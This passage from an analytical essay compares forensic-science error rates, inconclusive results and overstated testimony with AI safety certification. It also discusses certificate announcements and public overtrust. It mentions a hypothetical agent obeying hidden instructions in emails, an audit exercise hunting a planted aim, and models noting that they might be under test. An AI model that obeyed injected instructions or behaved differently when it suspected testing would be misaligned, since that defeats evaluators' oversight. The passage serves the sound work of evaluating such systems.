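The Defense Forensic Science Center was unhappy with the Sudoku-like studies and helped pay for a better one at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa. For *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014) bought 25 new Ruger pistols of one model and collected up to 800 cartridge cases from each. They sent each examiner 15 separate problems, and in each problem the examiner compared one questioned cartridge case with three from a known pistol. The known pistol had fired the questioned case in five problems but not in the other ten, and the examiners did not know the split.

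The 218 examiners who replied made 22 false identifications in 2,178 different-source comparisons, and 4 false eliminations in 1,090 same-source comparisons. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. The average false identification rate of 1% therefore describes hardly any of the examiners, because most made no false identifications and those five averaged four each in ten different-source comparisons. A defendant could not tell from the average which kind of examiner was testifying.

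PCAST accepted only one firearms study in 2016. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger study that the FBI and the Ames Laboratory ran later. It covered bullets as well as cartridge cases, and the researchers chose guns and steel-cased ammunition that tend to leave ambiguous marks. In the first round, 173 examiners made 20 false identifications in 2,842 different-source bullet comparisons and 26 in 2,835 cartridge-case comparisons. Ten of the examiners made all 20 errors on bullets.

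### The inconclusives problem

Examiners in the first Ames study answered "inconclusive" in 735 of the 2,178 different-source comparisons. In the second study, they did so in more than half. There are three ways of handling these answers, and the choice changes the error rate enormously:

| Different-source comparisons | First Ames, cartridge cases | Second Ames, bullets | Second Ames, cartridge cases |
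|---|---|---|---|
| False identifications | 22 | 20 | 26 |
| Inconclusives | 735 | 1,861 | 1,434 |
| Correct eliminations | 1,421 | 961 | 1,375 |
| **Error rate if inconclusives count as correct** | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| **Error rate if researchers drop them** | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| **Error rate if they count as errors** | 35% | 66% | 51% |

Baldwin and colleagues did not count inconclusives as errors, because the examiners' professional body, the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, tells its members to answer "inconclusive" when the marks are not clear enough to decide. Guns do sometimes leave poor marks, and the examiners judged 2.3% of the known cartridge cases unusable. An inconclusive answer also does not implicate anyone in a crime.

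However, poor marks cannot explain most of the 735 inconclusives, because the same pistols produced inconclusives in only 1% of same-source comparisons, against 34% of different-source ones. Laboratory rules are a better explanation. *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2025) reports that the association's guidelines urge caution about eliminating a gun of the right make and model from fine marks alone, and that many laboratories forbid it. In the first Ames study, 45 examiners answered "inconclusive" to all ten of their different-source problems, and 96 never used that answer.

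In the first Ames study, inconclusive results were about 33 times as common when the samples came from different guns as when they came from the same gun, so an inconclusive result was strong evidence of a different gun. Jurors would probably treat such a result as neutral rather than as favoring the defendant. In the second study the ratio was much lower, about three for bullets and two for cartridge cases.

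PCAST would exclude inconclusive results from the error rate reported to a jury, because the evidence against a defendant normally comes from an examiner who reached a conclusion. It gives the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusives, 10 false identifications and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. Counting the inconclusives as correct gives an error rate of 1%, although every conclusion the method reached was wrong.

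Leaving inconclusive answers out of the error rate can also mislead. Examiners who know they are in a study can avoid errors by answering "inconclusive" on the hard samples. Cuellar cites evidence that inconclusives are far more frequent in studies than in casework. If examiners in real cases reach conclusions on samples they would call inconclusive in a study, the 1.5% error rate is too low for casework.

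The case for counting inconclusives as errors is that every test sample has a true answer and the examiner failed to give it. If inconclusives didn't count as errors, an examiner could earn a perfect record by never deciding anything. Collaborative Testing Services, which sells proficiency tests to forensic laboratories, scored them as errors until about 1998. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022) traces the change partly to firearms examiners' high error rates. But "inconclusive" may be the only right answer for a badly smeared bullet, and anyone who read the 35% as the chance of a false accusation would be seriously misled.

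PCAST's rate seems the best single number to give a juror, provided that the share of inconclusives is given with it. Whether jurors should hear such rates at all is a separate dispute. If researchers publish all three counts, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### Missing answers and volunteers

All these studies relied on volunteers, many of whom never finished. Khan and Carriquiry found that about a third of those who enrolled in the 2011 fingerprint study returned nothing, as did 23% in the first Ames study and at least 32% in the second. Those who took part in the second Ames study left roughly 35% of their comparisons unanswered over its several rounds. In a later study of palm prints, 328 examiners enrolled, but only 185 gave a decision on any different-source pair.

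Missing answers make the error rate too low if examiners skip the comparisons they would have got wrong, but do little harm if they are missing at random. To show how large the effect could be, Khan and Carriquiry simulated a study with 173 examiners, ten of them very prone to error, in which about 18% of answers went missing. The simulated examiners skipped 87% of the comparisons they would have got wrong. The remaining answers closely resembled the second Ames study's bullet results and had a false-identification rate of 0.7%. With the skipped comparisons included, the rate was 3.6%.

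The 87% was an assumption, and Khan and Carriquiry say that the simulation does not estimate the true rate. The study's researchers later released some of their data, in which every false identification came from an examiner with no missing answers, unlike in the simulation. The palm-print study provides some evidence of a real problem. Examiners employed outside the United States made half the false identifications in that study. They were 19% of the examiners whose records could be analysed but 29% of those who left more than half their answers blank. This evidence is weak, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

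Volunteers may also differ from the examiners who testify. The second Ames study accepted only members of the professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories in the United States. Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts in a legal database and found that 38% were both members of the association and public employees. Their 60 experts were not a random sample either, but the Ames study's entry rules could easily have excluded some weaker examiners.

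Researchers who run these studies usually reply that examiners are busy. Chumbley and colleagues report that some volunteers dropped out before opening a packet, once they realised how much work it would be, so those volunteers cannot have been avoiding hard samples. But Khan and Carriquiry point out that a busy examiner who does open the packet may still do the easy samples first.

The study teams also argue that their tests were harder than ordinary work, so the measured rates may be an upper limit for casework. Monson, Smith and Peters (2023), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, note that participants in the second Ames study could not examine the gun itself or ask a colleague to check their conclusions. The U.S. Department of Justice similarly argued in its reply to PCAST that the studies leave out laboratories' quality checks, and that a rate from one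 experimental design does not apply to every laboratory and case. If so, a low rate does not apply to all of them either, yet the FBI Laboratory has cited the second Ames study in court as support for a "very low false positive rate".

A second examiner would probably catch some errors. In Miami-Dade, second examiners checked 15 of the 42 false identifications and confirmed none of them. The Justice Department had suggested to PCAST that the two examiners' error rates could be multiplied, so two rates of 1% would give a combined rate of 1 in 10,000. PCAST objected that this works only if the examiners err independently, and prints that mislead one examiner are likely to mislead the other. The same objection applies to two AI auditors who run the same tests.

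In the harshest assessment, *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024), four statisticians reviewed 28 studies and concluded that error rates in the field remain unknown. No research team had calculated in advance how many guns and examiners it needed, and none could show that its guns, ammunition and examiners were typical of casework. These flaws are a convincing reason not to quote 1% as the error rate of firearms examiners in general, but they don't make the studies worthless. In the first Ames study, examiners made identifications in 1,075 of 1,090 same-source comparisons and 22 of 2,178 different-source ones, and missing answers could not plausibly explain a gap that wide.

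### Certificates and eliminations

A safety certificate is closer to a forensic elimination than to an identification. An examiner who eliminates a gun has looked for signs that it fired the bullet and reports that it did not, just as an evaluator who passes an AI system has looked for a dangerous property and reports that it is absent. A false pass therefore corresponds to a false elimination, and forensic researchers have paid much less attention to false eliminations than to the better-known false identifications.

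Cuellar went back to the 28 firearms studies and found that only 45% reported both kinds of error. PCAST's own table of firearms results lists false identifications and omits false eliminations. Yet neither rate means much alone, because an examiner who eliminated every gun would never make a false identification. Where researchers did count both, false eliminations were usually the commoner error:

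| Study | False identifications | False eliminations |
|---|---|---|
| FBI fingerprints, 2011 | 6 of 4,083 (0.15%) | 450 of 5,969 (7.5%) |
| Miami-Dade fingerprints, 2014 | 42 of 1,398 (3.0%, disputed) | 235 of 3,177 (7.4%) |
| First Ames, cartridge cases | 22 of 2,178 (1.0%) | 4 of 1,090 (0.4%) |
| Second Ames, bullets | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 41 of 1,405 (2.9%) |
| Second Ames, cartridge cases | 26 of 2,835 (0.9%) | 25 of 1,420 (1.8%) |

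The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* reports that the palm-print study also had a lower rate of false identifications (0.7%) than of false eliminations (9.5%). It describes this as a general preference among examiners, who would rather miss a match than declare a false one. All these rates include inconclusive results in the total.

The preference for wrong eliminations over wrong identifications follows from the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Cuellar argues that this preference doesn't account for cases with a closed pool of suspects. If only three guns could have fired the bullet, and the examiner wrongly eliminates the one that did and correctly eliminates another, suspicion falls on the third gun's owner, who is innocent.

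Fingerprint examiners are cautious about accusing anyone, but AI safety evaluators should normally worry more about passing an unsafe system than about raising a false alarm. A false alarm takes up the developer's time and may delay a release, whereas a false pass puts everyone who relies on the certificate at risk.

AI evaluators do not appear to publish false-pass rates. They report how often a model failed the tests, as with the invoice agent's 2%, but not how often the tests would pass a dangerous model. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's 2025 exercise, in which one of four teams missed the planted aim. The teams were not comparable, and even if they had been, one miss in four would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as 75%.

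Some safety assessments are inconclusive. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the report published with the model, contains a clear example. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and related behaviour, examined early versions of the model. It found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's written reasoning often contained remarks that it might be in a test. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it judged that it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments.

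This was an honest answer, and Anthropic published it. The danger is that somebody later shortens it to "Apollo Research tested the model and found no flagrant misbehaviour", which is accurate but turns an inconclusive result into a pass. The first Ames study also suggests that inconclusive results need not be neutral. If dangerous models are better than safe ones at recognising tests, an inconclusive result is itself a mild warning sign, but nobody has measured whether they are better at it.

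### No failures in *n* tests

Suppose the invoice company repairs its agent, and the new version resists all 400 test emails. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. The formula for missing a rare trigger also gives the chance of a clean run, (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the agent's true failure rate and *n* the number of tests. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

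(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 400 clean tests, the agent could still obey up to about 0.75% of hidden instructions. With 100 clean tests the bound is 3%, and with 25 it is about 11%.

The rule holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the attacks that the agent will face. In a British fingerprint study from the 1990s, 130 experienced examiners compared a print from a beer mug with a print from a different source, and none made a false identification. Applying the rule to 130 answers gives a bound of about 1 in 43. But all 130 examiners compared the same pair of prints, so the study is weak evidence about other pairs. Likewise, if the invoice company's 400 emails are light rewrites of 20 basic tricks, the evaluator has closer to 20 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.75% to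 about 14%.

The same arithmetic applies to the evaluation's own error rate. To show that an evaluation wrongly passes fewer than 5% of dangerous systems, an evaluator would have to run it on about 60 independent systems known to be dangerous and catch every one. Sixty such frontier models would probably be hard to find, although the test might be feasible for simpler products such as invoice agents.

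### What a pass should do to belief

Even a buyer who knew the false-pass rate would have to work out what share of certified systems are dangerous before deciding how far to trust a certificate. If 100 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and a check catches 80% of the dangerous ones and passes 95% of the safe ones, it passes 20 dangerous systems and 855 safe ones. About 2.3% of the systems that pass (20 of 875) are therefore dangerous.

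The certificate is useful, since it cuts the risk from 10% to 2.3%. It is also much weaker than "safe". The result depends heavily on how many systems were dangerous to begin with:

| Share of dangerous systems the check catches | If 1% of all systems are dangerous | If 10% are | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 8.6% | 46% |

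Each cell gives the share of passed systems that are still dangerous, assuming that the check passes 95% of safe ones. In the bottom row, a pass barely changes the probability that a system is dangerous. The accuracy of such a check could still sound impressive. If 10% of systems are dangerous, the check gives the right verdict on 87.5% of all systems, but passing every system would be right for 90%.

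Inconclusive results can cause the same problem here as in the firearms studies. Suppose that for 30 of the 80 dangerous systems counted as caught, the evaluator actually reached no conclusion. If the issuer certifies those 30 because nobody found anything dangerous, 50 dangerous systems pass instead of 20, and the chance that a system that passed is dangerous rises from 2.3% to 5.5%.

Nobody knows what share of AI systems is dangerous. PCAST saw the same difficulty in court, where people can start with very different beliefs about whether two samples share a source. A check's error rates are still informative without an agreed starting point. If a check catches 80% of dangerous systems and passes 95% of safe ones, a pass divides the odds of danger by 4.75 (95% divided by 20%), whatever those odds were before. For the check in the bottom row, a pass divides the odds by only about 1.2.

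## Conclusions stated more strongly than the findings

Knowing a check's error rates will not help a buyer much if the issuer overstates the result. Overstatement is a separate fault from using a weak method. Bite-mark comparison would be just as inaccurate if dentists described their matches modestly. Fingerprint comparison mostly works, but after the 2004 Madrid train bombings an FBI examiner matched a print to a man in Oregon with "100 percent certainty", as quoted by PCAST. The match was wrong, and the FBI held the man for two weeks. Microscopic hair comparison had both faults, and the FBI later reviewed its examiners' testimony to count the overstatements.

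### The FBI hair review

A hair examiner compares more than 20 features of a hair from the crime scene with the same features in about 50 hairs from a known person. If the features are consistent, that person could be the source. But nobody knew how many other people could also be the source, whether ten or ten million. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) reports that senior FBI staff had accepted by 1985 that hair could not identify one individual, but FBI examiners went on implying in court that it could.

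In 2012 the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old cases with the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. By then, courts had exonerated three men who had been convicted partly on the testimony of three different FBI hair examiners. The reviewers began with about 21,700 cases involving hair evidence. They kept the roughly 3,000 from before 2000 in which an FBI examiner had linked a hair to the crime, the defendant was convicted, and nobody had tested the DNA.

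The four organisations agreed on what hair comparison could support, and defined three types of erroneous statement:

1. The examiner stated or implied that the hair came from one particular person and nobody else.
2. The examiner gave a probability, or called the match likely or rare in a way that could make jurors think valid statistics lay behind it.
3. The examiner cited the number of hairs the laboratory had compared, and how few from different people had looked alike, as evidence that this hair came from a particular person.

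The first results were announced on 20 April 2015. According to the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), the FBI had reviewed about 500 cases. In 268 of them, an examiner had given evidence against the defendant at trial, and in 257 of those (96%) the testimony contained at least one erroneous statement. The headline gave a more cautious figure of "at least 90 percent" of transcripts. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or in a laboratory report. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. States had already executed nine defendants, and five more had died of other causes on death row.

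Tucker (2015) recounts the case of Kirk Odom in *FBI hair analysis problems reveal limits of forensic science*. A woman identified Odom as the man who had raped and robbed her in 1981, and an FBI specialist testified that a hair on her nightgown was similar to his. Odom spent more than 20 years in prison before his release on parole in 2003. DNA tests later showed that neither the hair nor the semen from the scene was his, and in 2012 a judge overturned the conviction as a "grave miscarriage of justice".

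In January 2016 a Massachusetts judge granted George Perrot a new trial without DNA evidence of his innocence. The judge vacated his conviction partly because the FBI had acknowledged errors in its hair testimony. *Hair Microscopy* (2018), by the state's public defenders, the Committee for Public Counsel Services, calls this the first such ruling in the country to rest on changes in hair science alone. Perrot was fully exonerated in 2017.

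### Why testimony was worse than the written reports

By June 2018 the FBI had reviewed more transcripts, as well as laboratory reports from cases where it had no transcript. Texas ran a similar audit of its state and local examiners.

| Documents reviewed | Number | With an erroneous statement |
|---|---|---|
| FBI trial testimony, to March 2015 | 268 | 257 (96%) |
| FBI trial testimony, to June 2018 | 484 | 450 (93%) |
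| FBI laboratory reports, to June 2018 | 1,729 | 856 (50%) |
| Texas trial testimony, to August 2017 | 58 | 25 (43%) |

The FBI's standard was strict. It counted a transcript as erroneous if it contained one bad sentence, even if there was a caveat elsewhere, such as "it's not an exact science". But the 450 erroneous transcripts contained more than 2,000 errors, an average of four or five each, so the errors were not rare slips overall.

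Cole and colleagues think examiners overstated their findings more in court than in their reports because they wanted to help win the trial. They found one case in which they could compare an examiner's report with his testimony. In the Emerson Stevens case, former FBI examiner Myron Scholberg wrote that a hair was "microscopically like" the victim's and "could have originated from her", wording that would have passed the review. He testified similarly but added that the hair had "a unique pattern".

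The difference between testimony and reports could also have more ordinary causes. Testimony is longer than a report, so it has more room for error, and only the reports followed templates. Many of the reports probably came from cases that ended in guilty pleas, which may have differed from those that went to trial. The published figures cannot separate these causes, and the FBI has never released the transcripts or the names of the cases.

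The Texas figure suggests that overstatement was not inevitable. The FBI had trained hundreds of state and local examiners, yet the Texas examiners overstated their findings less than half as often as the FBI's own. Texas also counted a wider range of misleading statements, so lenient counting is unlikely to explain the gap.

### What the review did not measure

The 96% is not the share of hair matches that were wrong, because the reviewers did not re-examine any hairs. An examiner could exaggerate about a hair that really was the defendant's, so the figure is compatible with any rate of wrong matches. It also does not show how many of the defendants were innocent, since hair was often only one part of the prosecution's case.

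The FBI's 2002 DNA check is better evidence about wrong matches. It found that 9 of 80 hair matches were between hairs from different people. PCAST points out that the examiners in those nine cases may have done nothing wrong, because two people's hair can look alike by chance. The Justice Department was still citing a 1974 study that had found only nine indistinguishable pairs in 370,230 comparisons of hairs from different people, or about 1 in 40,000. Its single examiner knew that every pair came from different people, which gave him a reason to look for differences. The study also measured how often hairs from different people looked alike, but a juror needs something closer to the 2002 figure, which is the share of declared matches that were false.

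A carefully worded match can also be wrong. In a 1999 Wisconsin case, an expert testified only that Thomas Murphy "could have" been the source of a hair on the victim's bed. A year later the court granted Murphy a new trial on the ground that the comparison was inconclusive.

When Cole and colleagues applied the FBI's categories to 99 exonerations involving examiners from outside the FBI, they classed the testimony as appropriate in 61% of them. They conclude that phrases like "consistent with" did at least as much damage as blatant overstatement. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they lacked complete transcripts for most of their cases and may have missed some erroneous statements. A phrase can also appear in many wrongful convictions just because examiners used it often. But they are right to object to such phrases, because "could be the source" covers everything from very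 likely to very unlikely, and examiners cannot fix that with careful wording when nobody has measured the probability.

### "Zero error rate" and "reasonable scientific certainty"

PCAST listed claims that courts should "never permit", including "zero" or "negligible" error rates, "100 percent certainty", identification "to the exclusion of all other sources", and proof "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty". These all break PCAST's rule that experts may claim no more than studies support. If a method makes false identifications 1 time in 50, an examiner should not imply that a particular match is more reliable than that.

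No laboratory test has an error rate of zero. Even in DNA profiling, where chance matches are extremely rare, people can mix up or contaminate samples, and these errors may be hundreds of times more likely than a chance match. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases. He had divided the one mistake the FBI knew of by the 11 million identifications it had made over 11 years, which assumes that the FBI had discovered every mistake.

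Some experts who made such claims may have been sincere. In court, "error" tends to mean a blunder, so an examiner who followed every procedure could honestly deny making one. Scientists also count as errors the cases in which a correctly followed procedure gives the wrong answer. The Justice Department's 2016 draft guidance on hair used the narrower meaning when it called a chance match a "limitation of the science" and not an error, even though a chance match can implicate an innocent defendant just as a blunder can.

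The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Use of the Term "Reasonable Scientific Certainty"* (2016) found that "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" has "no scientific meaning", although it sounds like a threshold that the evidence has passed. No discipline has an agreed definition of how certain "reasonable" is, and scientists do not normally use the phrase outside court. Neither *Frye* nor *Daubert* requires it, but lawyers and judges kept asking for it out of habit, and experts obliged. When an expert is reasonably certain that a trace is "probably" the defendant's, jurors have two vague quantities to combine. Later that year, the Justice Department told its laboratories and prosecutors to stop using the phrase unless a judge or the law required it.

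Judges elsewhere have been more relaxed. The Irish Times' *Beware of forensic experts expressing certainty* describes a 2014 case in which Ireland's Supreme Court dismissed an appeal although a police fingerprint expert had said he had "no doubt" about a match. The court saw no single correct way for experts to express their confidence. An examiner who honestly reports having no doubt is describing his own state of mind, but jurors need to know how often examiners with no doubt turn out to be wrong. At the trial of the Birmingham Six, who were wrongly convicted of bombing two English pubs in 1974, a chemist said he was "99.9 per cent" satisfied that two of them had handled explosives. He had used only a screening test, which had produced no conclusive findings.

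### From a test result to a badge

Sometimes the expert is careful and somebody else overstates the result. In the Central Park jogger case, a hair expert testified that hairs found on Kevin Richardson, one of the teenagers wrongly convicted of the attack, "could have" come from the victim, but the prosecutor told the jury in her closing speech that a hair "matched". After DNA evidence cast doubt on the convictions, an FBI unit chief said the hairs had not been suitable for comparison.

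A company's marketing staff are in a similar position to that prosecutor. They did not run the tests, and they want the audience to act on the result. The invoice agent's 2% failure rate could become a badge in three small steps:

| Document | Wording | Scope lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Test finding | "The March version obeyed hidden instructions in 8 of 400 English emails, with the spam filter on. Two people wrote the attacks in an afternoon." | None yet |
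| Report summary | "The agent resisted 98% of hidden-instruction attacks." | The version, the language, the filter and the weakness of the attacks |
| Press release | "Independent testing confirms that our agent protects customers from email fraud." | The failure rate, and the fact that the test covered only one kind of fraud |
| Badge | "Safety certified" | The kind of danger |

The summary is true of the 400 emails, but "attacks" now seems to mean attacks in general. The press release then changes "resisted" to "protects", which turns a test result into an untested prediction about what will happen to customers. By the last step, a buyer could reasonably think the certificate covers leaks of bank details, which the evaluator never looked for.

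Sales copy can just as easily contain the three types of error from the hair review. "Our agent cannot be tricked" is an absolute claim based on a limited test. "98% safe" turns a result on one set of emails into a probability of safety. "Our auditors have checked 300 agents and no customer has reported a loss" uses experience as proof of accuracy. Like the FBI's figure of one in 11 million, it assumes somebody would have noticed every failure.

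### How companies announce ISO 42001 certificates

Announcements mix careful and careless wording, often on the same page. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work and sets no pass mark for any model. It is a good test of companies' wording because they are tempted to describe it as something more.

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate that January. The opening sentence accurately states that the company had achieved "accredited certification" under the standard "for our AI management system". The announcement also names the certifier, Schellman Compliance, and the body that accredited it, and gives the location of the certificate, so a sceptical buyer could check all of this.

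Other parts are worded more loosely. In the headline, Anthropic describes the certification as being "for responsible AI", and in the text it adds that the certification "underscores our commitment to AI safety". A company's willingness to undergo an audit is some evidence of commitment, but weak evidence about how a model behaves. Anthropic also lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the elements of its framework. An auditor under this standard examines whether the company has such a process, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the auditor had confirmed that the systems behave as intended.

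Salesforce went much further in an undated announcement. It reported "ISO 42001 accreditation for Agentforce, Einstein (AI Platform) and Slack AI". Naming these products could be a legitimate way to show which parts of the business the management system covers, but the sentence makes it sound as if the products themselves had passed. "Accreditation" is also the wrong word, since it applies to certifiers. Salesforce told customers that auditors had "validated that Salesforce's AI is built and run with transparency and responsibility", and that the result "isn't just a badge — it's proof" of good governance. It also quoted a partner at the accounting firm BDO, who called the milestone "a testament to the dedication and excellence of Salesforce", although an ISO certificate records only that an organisation met a set of requirements.

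A headline can state a certificate's scope correctly. *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system* (Elmer, 2025) does this, so even someone who reads only the headline will understand that the certificate covers the management system. Elmer is the company's general counsel, which may help to explain the precision. The text still takes the certificate as a sign of commitment to "accountable, secure, and ethical AI practices". *Abnormal AI Earns ISO 42001 for Responsible AI* (TechIntelPro, 2025), about a security company's certificate, correctly refers to "AI Management Systems" in its first sentence but leaves the term out of its headline.

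These four companies are too few to show how common overstatement is, and all four announcements concerned the same standard, ISO 42001. The White House accord's wording also shifts, from checking controls to monitoring "model safety", which suggests that overstatement is not limited to that standard.

Headlines matter because other people copy and shorten them. The day after Anthropic's announcement, Harshit (2025), in *Anthropic bags ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI*, repeated its headline phrase and called Anthropic the first among leading AI "bots" to receive the certificate. Seven months later, the headline of *Claude & Co. Secure ISO Certificate* (2025) named the company's models as the recipients and described the certificate as a new standard for "AI Security". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Becomes One of the First Frontier AI Labs to Achieve ISO* did better by keeping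 the words "for its AI management system" and attributing the claim about commitment to safety to Anthropic, but it added, without attribution, that the certificate reflected an "investment in ethical AI".

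## Whether jurors and users trust expert findings and certificates too much

Overstated wording does harm only if it changes what people believe or do. Jurors might discount an expert who overstates findings, and buyers might ignore badges. Most experiments on jurors and AI users show only whether trust rose or fell, and a rise in trust may be reasonable.

### What counts as overtrust

Overtrust is a measurable form of unwarranted trust, in which a person believes a source is more accurate than it is or relies on it more than its accuracy justifies. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the source's accuracy. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) complain in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that researchers often study calibration through general ratings of trust, without comparing those ratings with the system's performance.

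In the imaginary market, 10% of all AI systems are dangerous, but only 2.3% of those that pass are. A buyer who sees the certificate and lowers her estimate of the risk from 10% to 5% trusts the system more than before but still less than she should, while a buyer who lowers it to 0.1% trusts the system far too much. Both might answer "4 out of 5" when a researcher asks how much they trust the system, so the researcher could not tell from the rating which buyer trusts it too much.

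Researchers need to measure behaviour separately from belief, because people can act on a certificate without believing it. When a system gives advice, researchers can count how often people follow wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject correct advice (under-reliance). Belief still matters, because overestimating a system can reduce vigilance and oversight, according to *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025).

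### What people believe about forensic accuracy

Surveys of the public come closest to showing overtrust in forensic science, since researchers have measured some of the true error rates. Jonathan Koehler, writing in Judicature, describes giving three statements to 322 Americans eligible for jury service:

- A century of scientific tests has repeatedly shown that everyone's fingerprints are unique.
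- Recent studies show that a competent examiner has less than a one in a million chance of matching DNA from two different people.
- Scientific tests provide a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that American courts have admitted.

All three are false. More than four in five people accepted each one, and 64% accepted all three. The third is the most worrying for certificates, because it suggests that people assume somebody has measured the error rate. (Since every statement was false, anyone inclined to agree with whatever a survey asks would also count as misinformed, so the percentages may be somewhat too high.)

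Koehler also cites a study in which people estimated how often examiners err in five forensic fields. The median guesses ran from 1 in 100,000 for document examination to 1 in 10 million for DNA. In the FBI's 2011 fingerprint study, examiners made about one false identification in every 600 conclusive comparisons of prints from different fingers. Few people have a feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, and many may just have meant that examiners almost never err, which is still too optimistic for several of the methods that courts admit.

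Forensic examiners may not know their field's error rates well either. Murrie, Gardner and colleagues surveyed 183 forensic analysts for *Perceptions and estimates of error rates in forensic science*, published in 2019. The analysts thought errors of all kinds were rare, and false identifications the rarest. Most could not name a source for published error rates in their own field, and some of the analysts' estimates were unrealistically low.

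### What mock jurors do with the evidence

In a mock-jury experiment, volunteers read or watch a short version of a trial and give a verdict. Researchers change one detail, such as the expert's wording, and compare the verdicts.

The wording examiners use to report a match has affected jurors less than reformers hoped. In *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (2013), Garrett and Mitchell tested several ways of announcing a fingerprint match, from plain statements to claims of near certainty, and found that the choice had little effect on judgements of guilt. Participants gave the evidence less weight when the examiner admitted that an error was possible. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier found much the same for firearms in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (2020), with about 200 people reading each version. Several more cautious ways of declaring a match did not reduce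 guilty verdicts. Only the weakest wording, that the examiner could not exclude the defendant's gun, reduced them.

If these results hold in real trials, removing "100 percent certain" from testimony will not do much by itself, because jurors seem to assume a finding is certain when they hear "match". A safety badge could have a similar effect if buyers read "certified" as "safe" whatever the small print says.

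Telling jurors about error rates has a larger effect in some cases. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (2020), Garrett, Crozier and Grady gave 897 people written testimony about either fingerprints or a less familiar voice-comparison method. Information about errors reduced guilty votes when the evidence was a fingerprint, but not when it was a voice comparison, which people already doubted. This is roughly what we would expect if jurors start with too high an opinion of fingerprint evidence.

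In *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence* (2020), Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett varied an examiner's record on proficiency tests. In their first experiment, 1,398 people read a trial transcript in which the examiner had done well on the tests, had done badly, or gave no results. The bad record lowered the conviction rate, but the good record did not raise it above the rate for the examiner who gave no results. People had apparently assumed that an examiner in court must be good. In a second experiment, with 1,420 people, cross-examination increased the effect of a bad record.

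If buyers already assume that a product on sale is safe, a certificate will not raise their trust, and an experiment will show no effect from the certificate even if everybody trusts the product too much.

### Evidence that jurors trust statistics too little

Jurors can also give evidence less weight than it deserves. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 1% chance that the defendant left a trace, and then hears of a match that is 1,000 times as likely if he did as if he didn't. By *Bayes' rule*, the formula for updating a probability, the chance should rise to about 91%. Kaye and Koehler's 1991 review of early experiments of this kind, *Can Jurors Understand Probabilistic Evidence?*, found that mock jurors usually changed their estimates less than the rule requires. In a 2013 study by Martire, Kemp and colleagues, some people who heard that the evidence weakly supported the prosecution became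 less inclined to believe the prosecution, probably because they assumed that no stronger evidence existed.

Some of this caution may be sensible, since a juror who allows for laboratory mix-ups as well as coincidence should change their estimate less than the formula implies. Still, these experiments are good evidence that people don't simply accept the numbers they are given. The same juror could greatly overrate a method when nobody mentions its accuracy and then underrate it when an expert gives a figure.

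Mock juries are an imperfect guide to real ones. The volunteers usually read a few pages instead of hearing days of testimony, decide alone, and give verdicts that have no real consequences. A short summary also makes the one detail that researchers vary unusually easy to notice. Deliberation might correct a misunderstanding, or spread it if a confident juror shares it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which details can influence people than of how many real verdicts would change. A verdict alone also doesn't show that a juror trusted the expert too much, because the right verdict depends on the other evidence and on how much doubt the juror considers reasonable.

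### Experiments in which AI labels raised trust

Experiments on AI labels are more recent, and early results suggested that labels increase trust. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults who matched the population in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes scenario, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes scenario, such as music recommendation, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. They then learned about a label and rated the same AI again, this time as an AI with the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 in the high-stakes scenarios and from 66.7 to 73.3 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI also rose, by 8.4 and 4.6 points respectively.

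No control group gave two ratings without hearing about a label. People who read about a label and then see the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to find, so politeness may explain some of the increase.

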